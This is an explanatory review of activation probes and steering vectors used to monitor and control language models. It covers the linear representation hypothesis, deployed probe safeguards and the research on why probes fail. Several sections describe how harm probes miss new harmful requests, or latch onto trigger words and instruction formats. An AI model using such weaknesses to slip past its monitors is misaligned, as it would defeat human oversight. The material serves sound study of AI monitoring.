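# The limits of monitoring and steering AI models through concepts they already represent

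## How models are monitored and steered through internal concepts

Activation monitoring and activation steering supervise a large language model using the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than its input and output text. A monitor checks those numbers for signs of a concept, such as "harmful" or "deceptive", and raises an alarm when the signal is strong. Steering changes the numbers while the model runs to move its behaviour toward or away from the concept. Both methods add little computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. They depend on the model already having the concept in a form that simple arithmetic can detect or change, which may not be the case.

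The research programme took its name from *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, who divided it into reading a model's representations and controlling them. Researchers had been reading representations since at least 2016 by training small classifiers on the internal states of neural networks, and Zou and colleagues credit earlier work that controlled a model's output by adding vectors to its internal state. They combined reading and control into one programme and aimed it at safety-relevant concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. Researchers in the field use the word "concept" loosely. A survey of more than 130 papers, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), applies it to any feature a human can understand, including behaviours, tasks, pieces of knowledge and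 personality traits.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. Larger models have longer lists and more layers, so anyone monitoring a model has to choose which activations to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, after comparing layers on held-out data.

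A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. The same arithmetic works for a list of 4,096 numbers, which marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that activations from French text tend to lie further along one direction in this space than activations from English text. The position of a new activation along that direction then indicates how French the text is, and pushing the activation further along it should make the model's output more French. A concept that can be both read and changed in this way has a linear representation. The direction can combine thousands of entries in the list, so no single entry has to stand for "French".

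### Three operations

The standard tool for reading a concept is the logistic probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of each entry times its weight. The constant b shifts this total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the estimated probability that the concept is present. To train a probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b, but not the model itself, until p is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. The formula gives one score per token, so developers also need a rule for combining these scores into one verdict. McKenzie and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum, the last token's score alone, and several weighted averages.

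A second way to find a direction needs no training at all. It subtracts one average from another:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The quality of this difference-of-means vector, v, depends on the examples, because anything else that separates the two groups also ends up in v. If all the harmful examples are long and all the harmless ones are short, v will partly represent length. Using pairs of examples that differ only in the concept reduces this problem.

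Steering then adds a multiple of a vector to the activation and lets the remaining layers carry on from there:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model away from the concept. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the usual form of this formula, which adds the same vector to the activation of every token at a chosen layer.

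An example with two-number activations illustrates all three. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 1) and (4, 3), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). The simplest probe uses v as its weights, w = (3, 1), and sets b = −9 so that an activation halfway between the two averages scores exactly 0.5. If a new request produces the activation (3, 2), the probe computes 3×3 + 1×2 − 9 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the monitor raises an alarm. Steering with α = −0.5 moves the activation to (1.5, 1.5), which lowers the sum to −3 and the score to about 0.05.

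Subtracting v necessarily lowers the score of a probe built from v, but this arithmetic does not guarantee that the model will behave differently. Its behavior depends on what its later layers do with the altered numbers, so a change can be confirmed only by examining its output.

### Scoring a detector

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

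AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

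A monitor can have a good AUROC and still work poorly in practice, because real harm is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A detector with a 1% false positive rate then raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one, even if it catches every harmful exchange. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues also report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is a much harsher test. How harsh the test should be depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm does more damage if it blocks a user's answer than if it sends the exchange to a second, more careful check, which only takes some computing.

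### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now use probes in this way, as a first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguard that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. Its formula is the one above, except that h is the activations from several layers joined into one long vector. When the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text monitor, a separate language model that classifies the words. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the text monitor 0.45.

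Probes are appealing mostly because they require little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. They tested their system on a month of live traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Google has also developed probes for its Gemini models.

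### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this arithmetic assumes that concepts lie along directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis has become a very common premise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguished a weak form, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later commented that the title should have said the strong form *is* wrong.

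Someone building a safeguard cannot rely on the weak form of the hypothesis alone. Even if some concepts have directions, "helps a poisoner" may not have one in a given model at a given layer. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only after the researcher has specified the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. On their view, a direction for sentiment in one model's middle layers is not evidence of a direction for deception in another's.

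The word "linear" is also somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledge that the company's earlier definition conflated two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector, and two features present together appear as the sum of their vectors. A feature could span several dimensions and still satisfy the second claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Linear probes and steering vectors each work with one direction at a time, so the one-dimensional claim matters most for them.

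### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three ideas behind the phrase "linear representation". In the subspace idea, pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" differ along a common direction. In the measurement idea, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention idea, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated concepts. They illustrated intervention with the fragment "Long live the", which Llama-2-7B was most likely to complete with "king". As they added more of a male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

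Park and colleagues proved that the three ideas fit together, given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. But the proof covers only the model's final layer, where activations are turned directly into predictions of the next word. Probes and steering vectors mostly act on earlier layers, where nothing guarantees that the direction used to read a concept can also be used to change it.

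One reason the vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that steers it is geometric. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1). An activation with two units of cat and three of happy is then (5, 3). The vector that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" is (1, −1), which gives 5 − 3 = 2. The vector that reads "happy" is (0, 1), which gives 3. Steering with the vector that reads "cat" changes the activation to (6, 2), which has two more units of cat but one less of happy. Adding (1, 0), the vector that represents "cat", would instead raise cat by one unit and leave happy unchanged. Such overlaps are common in any model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

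A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Park and colleagues give a simple case: if the French texts in the training examples happened to be mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to respond partly to French. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out a less obvious route for probes that predict a quantity, such as a person's year of birth. They break the activations into uncorrelated directions and show that the probe's weight on each one is

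weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights that the developer may set. With no penalty, λ = 0, and a direction along which activations hardly vary has almost nothing in the denominator. A trace of chance correlation with the target then earns it an enormous weight. In Llama-2-7B an unpenalised probe matched the birth years in its own training data closely. But when Emneby and colleagues took one person's value along the probe's direction and put it into another person's activation, the decade of birth that the model predicted barely moved. With a well-chosen penalty, the probe found a direction that did move it.

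A monitor can rely on a direction that has no effect on the model's behaviour, as long as the direction still correlates with the concept on new cases. Steering, by contrast, works only if changing the direction affects what the later layers compute. Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it. They reasonably concluded that a direction that does control behaviour also deserves more trust as a reading.

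### Three ways the concept can be missing

Either method can fail before anyone tries to evade it, simply because the model lacks the concept in the form the method needs.

The concept may be weakly encoded in the activations, so that it is faint, inconsistent across contexts, or mixed with other concepts. The relation between a company and its chief executive may be an example. Their names rarely occur together in training text, and Lee and colleagues report that researchers looked for a linear representation of the relation and did not find one.

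A model may also encode a concept nonlinearly, so that it can't be read from any single direction but can be read by a more flexible function. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and projecting a circle onto a straight line does not preserve the order of its points.

Or the harm may be new, meaning that it is rare or absent in the model's training data or in the examples developers used to build the safeguard. A fraud that exploits a payment system launched after the model's training ended would be rare or absent in both.

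## Testing whether a model represents a concept

Before relying on a probe or a steering vector, a developer needs some evidence that the model represents the concept. A probe's score is the obvious evidence, but it depends on the labels, the examples and the probe as much as on the model. A probe can score highly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept in the examples. It can also score poorly on something the model encodes well, because the researcher's definition of the concept doesn't match the model's representation.

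### The definition of the concept

A small model called OthelloGPT gives a clear example of a misleadingly low score. Its developers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board, to predict which moves were legal next. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes gave poor results. This suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

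The problem was how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two sets of labels. Linear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with 62% to 75% accuracy, depending on the layer. That is not much better than guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, which scores 62%. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to about 99% from the middle layers onward.

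The second set of labels, "mine" and "yours", suits the model's task better. The model predicts moves for black and white in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move require only knowing whose disc is whose. A disc's colour then depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If we write "mine" as 1 and "yours" as −1, and black's turn as 1 and white's as −1, a disc is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs of points have their centre at (0, 0), so no straight line separates them, and a linear probe for "black" fails even though the model has the information needed to work out the colour. A company's definition of "harmful" could get a low score for the same reason, if the model uses different distinctions to represent requests.

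Lee and colleagues use OthelloGPT to support their demand for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, which they turn into a definition. A model linearly represents a feature at a given layer, over a dataset D, if some weights W and b satisfy

average over D of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for input x, y(x) is the correct label, and ε is the error that the researcher is willing to tolerate. With an allowed error rate of 5%, OthelloGPT linearly represents "mine" in its middle layers and does not linearly represent "black" in any layer. Changing the dataset can also reverse the answer. Lee and colleagues mention GloVe, an early method for turning words into vectors, which solved 75% of the word analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Without these details, they argue, nothing could refute the claim that *some* features are linear, because its defenders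 can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

Under their definition, saying that the model uses a representation is a separate claim. A researcher can establish it only by changing the representation and seeing the output change accordingly.

### High scores from shallow cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven open models (4 to 72 billion parameters) to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes used the last layer's activation at each request's last token. Their accuracy exceeded 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests.

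Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the requests. The rate was below 30% for 13 of the 14 combinations of model and training set. On AdvBench, a similar set, the probes detected between 0.4% and 43.4%.

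These are detection rates at one fixed threshold, because the HarmBench and AdvBench tests contained only harmful requests. A probe with a badly placed threshold can miss every harmful request and still tend to score harmful requests above harmless ones. So the collapse shows that the probes were useless for flagging harmful requests in new data at that threshold, but they may still have carried information about harm.

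To find out what the probes had picked up, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words, on the same data. These classifiers scored 84% to 100% on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. Next, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites to remove the typical pattern of an instruction, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark full of alarming words ("How to kill a Python process").

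Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on instruction formats and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix the problem, which was just as bad in models without safety training. The evidence is fairly convincing, although the rewrites are odd test cases. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, and suggested "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", but text like that resembles neither half of the training data.

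### A missing concept or narrow training data

None of this shows that the models lacked a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests correctly, including those from HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers therefore blame the probing method rather than the models' understanding.

The training data may cause much of the problem. If nearly all the harmful examples are "How to" questions and nearly all the harmless ones are not, a probe that detects this format fits the data as well as one that detects harm.

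Training on more varied data helps, up to a point. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and repeatedly trained a probe on 17 of the datasets, then tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when every dataset contributed to training. The probe caught 43% of HarmBench without having trained on it, while Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model caught 29% and 7.5%. But the more varied data did not remove the shortcut. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations alone 89% of the time, and several datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to label their prompts correctly.

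A probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. Fomin's detection rate on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% when the probe read the last token before the model's answer instead of the last token of the user's message. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction to classify the request and read the activation at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC for HarmBench, again left out of training, from 0.81 to 0.91. Labels called "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not come from naming the concept. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads true harmfulness, but their result shows that a mediocre score can come from how the researcher read the model. It also suggests that some distinctions become easy to read only once the model is prompted to make them.

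In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested the narrow-data explanation more directly by comparing broad training data with closely matched data. Each matched pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic with similar framing, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz built difference-of-means probes for five models from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

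The probes did worse as alarms than those figures suggest. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the broad data, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

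Schwarz then trained new probes on the matched pairs in three of the models. AUROC on pairs left out of training rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contained information that separated the harmful requests from the legitimate ones, but training on the broad data had not isolated it. This strongly supports the narrow-data explanation.

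It is less clear whether that information amounts to a concept of harm. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on the 70 pairs using only word or character frequencies also reached an AUROC of about 0.955. Adding the activations to a text-only classifier's predictions produced no measurable improvement. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone chose and labelled them, so small regularities in wording may reveal the labels.

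However, word and character classifiers trained on the *broad* data scored 0.976 to 0.987 on that data, close to the activation probes, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, barely better than guessing. The activation probes' scores fell considerably less, so the probes were evidently detecting something beyond the word and character patterns that these classifiers could use. The two kinds of detector performed similarly only on familiar data. This weakens the inference that Wang and colleagues drew from the success of naive Bayes, since their comparison also used familiar data.

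The XSTest results are another reason to avoid general conclusions. Wang and colleagues' probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of its harmless questions, while Schwarz's original probes did so on no more than 1.2%. The two sets of probes differed in training data, in how they read the activations and in how the researchers set the threshold, so neither figure shows whether language models represent harm.

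### Control tasks and minimal pairs

One way to find out how much of a score comes from the probe itself is to give it something meaningless to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

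selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its slightly higher score on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. ELMo's first layer gave better accuracy than its second, but worse selectivity.

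*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random tags in control tasks do not behave like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read activations from a model with random weights. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity does not cleanly separate the two.

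A random-label control can show that a probe did not simply memorise its answers, but not which of several correlated properties it detects. For example, a linear probe that detects trigger words would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and so would look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

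A more targeted control preserves the suspected shortcut and removes any other link between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one for probes that predict success or failure from a model's activations. Success rates varied with the activation's position, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were using more than position.

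The equivalent control for a harm probe would shuffle labels within each dataset. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, each training set combined an entirely harmful dataset with an entirely harmless one. Shuffling labels within those datasets would change nothing, so the control probe would be identical to the real one and the selectivity would be zero. The 98% scores therefore could not show whether the probe detected harm or only which dataset an example came from.

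If both examples in a minimal pair have the same topic, format and length, a probe can't use these to predict the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) built its own datasets this way because the words alone predict the label in many public safety datasets. Schwarz's pairs are looser, with similar framing but different wording, which may be why word-based classifiers could learn to separate them. Even with strict pairs, if "bomb" appears only in harmful examples and "bread" only in harmless ones, a probe can succeed by detecting "bomb". The same words therefore need to appear in both harmful and harmless examples, such as "kill a person" and "kill a process". If a probe succeeds on such pairs, and on pairs about topics it never trained on, that is good evidence that the activations encode the distinction, but no evidence about whether the model acts on it.

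### Steering and removal

Steering tests whether a direction can affect behaviour. Nanda and colleagues used it to check their interpretation of OthelloGPT. They added a vector to the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Steering reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for a more complicated method based on nonlinear probes. A direction unrelated to the board would be unlikely to produce such specific changes.

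Most steering experiments have no equivalent of the altered board, so their results are weaker evidence that a model represents a concept. If adding a vector makes a model refuse more requests, that shows the vector is sufficient to cause refusals at the strength used. The model's refusals may normally depend on something else, and many other vectors would also disturb its behaviour if they were large enough. Comparing the vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length is useful, as is checking that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

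To find out whether the model *needs* a direction, researchers remove it and see what breaks. If u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

h' = h − (h·u)u

removes whatever part of the activation lies along u. The original probe then gives every input the same score. If the model's behaviour changes too, it is tempting to conclude that the model relied on the concept, and if nothing happens, that it did not.

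Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a finer version of this test to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that were near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

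The probe therefore used a mixture of features, and most of those it weighted heavily had little effect on the answer. The contrast was smaller in five repeated runs, at 10.5% against 5.9%. In one breakdown, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. So the shared features influenced which word the model chose, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they encoded the model's knowledge of what is true.

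A more basic flaw in removing a single direction is that the concept can remain in the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a model stores a concept y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on the altered activations reads the second copy perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the concept is still there. If they use the second, the model's behavior doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it never needed the concept.

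Jiang trained small models on tasks with a known internal state, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After removing one direction, Jiang found that a retrained probe recovered its original accuracy in every case, for instance 98.7% before removal and 98.8% after. Researchers can address this by repeatedly training a linear probe and removing its direction until no linear probe beats chance. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any removal of that size would do.

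On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while random removal eliminated less than 4%. These results reversed the earlier conclusions and showed that the models had depended on the information.

Repeated removal is the strongest of these tests for whether a model uses a concept, but it gets harder as models grow and spread information over more dimensions. Even in models of 130 and 160 million parameters, which are small by current standards, Jiang reduced the probe to chance accuracy within a budget of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs. The procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can read. In one run on a smaller model, a retrained probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task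 as well as before. Either the information had survived in a nonlinear form, or the model could get it from somewhere else.

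## Why some concepts become linear directions and others do not

If a language model has a direction for a concept, that direction formed while training adjusted the model to predict the next token, and developers did not build it in. Any explanation has to start with next-token prediction to show why "male" has a direction and "helps a poisoner" may not.

### The pull of next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, worked with a simplified picture of language. In this picture a few yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "male", determine the next word. The text so far settles some of them and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "male", so the next word could be "king" or "queen". The model turns the text x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every possible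 next word y, and computes

probability of y after x ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Real language models use the same formula in their last step, where f(x) is the last layer's activation.

Under this formula, the log odds of "king" over "queen" are f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)). Suppose that in every text that leaves sex open, the odds of male over female are the same for rulers as for everyone else. Then f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) for all those texts. The two differences must therefore agree in every direction that the texts' vectors cover, so "male" is a single direction there. This condition holds exactly only when the concepts are independent, which real concepts rarely are.

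Jiang and colleagues added a second argument about gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model through many small corrections. After "He is the", the probability of "queen" should be almost zero. The model's probability formula never produces an exact zero, so training can always improve the prediction by pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. Let w be the text's vector and v the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". In a simplified version of the problem, the model's error is exp(−w·v), and each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of w to v. The same text pushes the difference between "man" and "woman" in the same direction. As both differences grow, their starting points matter less, and they become parallel.

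Jiang and colleagues proved this for a reduced problem with one text vector for each value of the concept. They also simulated three to seven concepts with randomly generated probabilities. The vectors for a given concept were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel). The same pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B, but it was weaker.

As Lee and colleagues point out, this proof covers only the last layer, like Park and colleagues' proof, so it offers no support for a probe on an earlier layer. The theory also deals with concepts that the next word reveals. Whether an answer would help a poisoner seldom determines any particular next word, so the pressure to give that concept a direction is probably weaker and less direct.

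Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which the range of training texts was too narrow, and the direction for the second concept depended on whether the first was present. A wider range of texts removed this dependence. Similarly, if a harm appears in only a few kinds of training text, a model could end up with one direction for "fraud" in emails and another in source code.

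### More concepts than dimensions

A model also has limited room for separate directions. Llama-2-7B's activations can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of all written language needs many more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important features when features were common, but packed several into overlapping directions when features were rare.

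The reason is easiest to see with two features, A and B, and a single dimension. Let A add 1 to the stored number and B add −1. A positive number then means A and a negative one means B. This works unless both are present, when they cancel to zero and the network misses both. Suppose A occurs in a fraction pA of texts and B, independently, in a fraction pB, and that missing them costs IA and IB. The average costs are

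sharing the dimension: pA·pB·(IA + IB)

dropping B: pB·IB

Sharing gives a lower error than representing only A when pA, the fraction of texts that contain A, is less than IB/(IA + IB), where IA and IB are the importance of each feature. If the two features matter equally, A has to be present in fewer than half of all texts. If A matters 99 times as much as B, it has to be present in fewer than 1%.

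B's own frequency cancels out of that comparison, but it matters when a third feature competes for the same place. Storing B reduces the loss by pB·(IB − pA·(IA + IB)), so of two equally important candidates, the more common one reduces it more and is stored. A rare harm is therefore at a disadvantage unless mistakes about it make next-token predictions much worse, which has little to do with how much damage the harm does in the world.

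Superposition also stores concepts imperfectly. In the example, a monitor for B works on every text that contains B alone and fails on every text that contains both A and B.

### Directions that a linear probe cannot read

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis usually combines. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a linear probe that recovers its strength to within a small error ε. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, which requires more dimensions for the same number of features.

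Suppose a model stores m features, of which at most k are present in any one text. Ignoring constant factors, the number of dimensions it needs is

with nonlinear readers: k·log(m/k) is enough

with linear probes: at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m is enough

The square arises because overlaps between feature directions can add up. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are present and all their overlaps push a probe's score the same way, the error is about k/√d, and keeping it below ε takes at least k²/ε² dimensions. The factor log m allows for the pairs, among many features, that overlap more than is typical. A nonlinear decoder can do better because it searches for a small set of features that would together produce the whole activation, and so attributes each overlap to the feature that caused it. A linear probe scores one feature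 without identifying which others are present.

The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a model can store a very large number of features and still read each one linearly. The number of features present at once is the tighter constraint. Doubling it roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear reader needs, but roughly quadruples the dimensions linear probes need. The lower bound on dimensions for linear probes also applies when they only have to classify a feature as present or absent, so the constant and sigmoid in a logistic probe do not remove the limit.

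These bounds are hard to apply to a particular model because they leave out constant factors and nobody knows k. They also require the error to be small for every possible combination of k features. In most real texts the overlaps partly cancel, so a monitor that can tolerate occasional mistakes needs fewer dimensions than the bound suggests. The result does establish that a linear probe can fail even when the concept has its own direction.

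### The dispute over overlapping concepts

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how much concepts overlap in real models. Most of the evidence concerns neurons, the units inside each layer. A neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. Anthropic (2023) had argued that neurons were the wrong units to study because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for these mixed responses.

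Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves, and estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

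Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

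The view that each neuron has one meaning fits strong firings best. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in one model to zero, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also grant that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. A small rise in average prediction error is also weak reassurance about a rare harm, because losing the discarded values would hardly change that average even if they carried all the information about the harm.

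More importantly, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their directions would still overlap. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, which all add their vectors to the same 4,096 numbers. That many vectors cannot all be at right angles, so a probe reading the activation would still face interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron has several meanings. Evidence against polysemanticity therefore does not refute the capacity argument.

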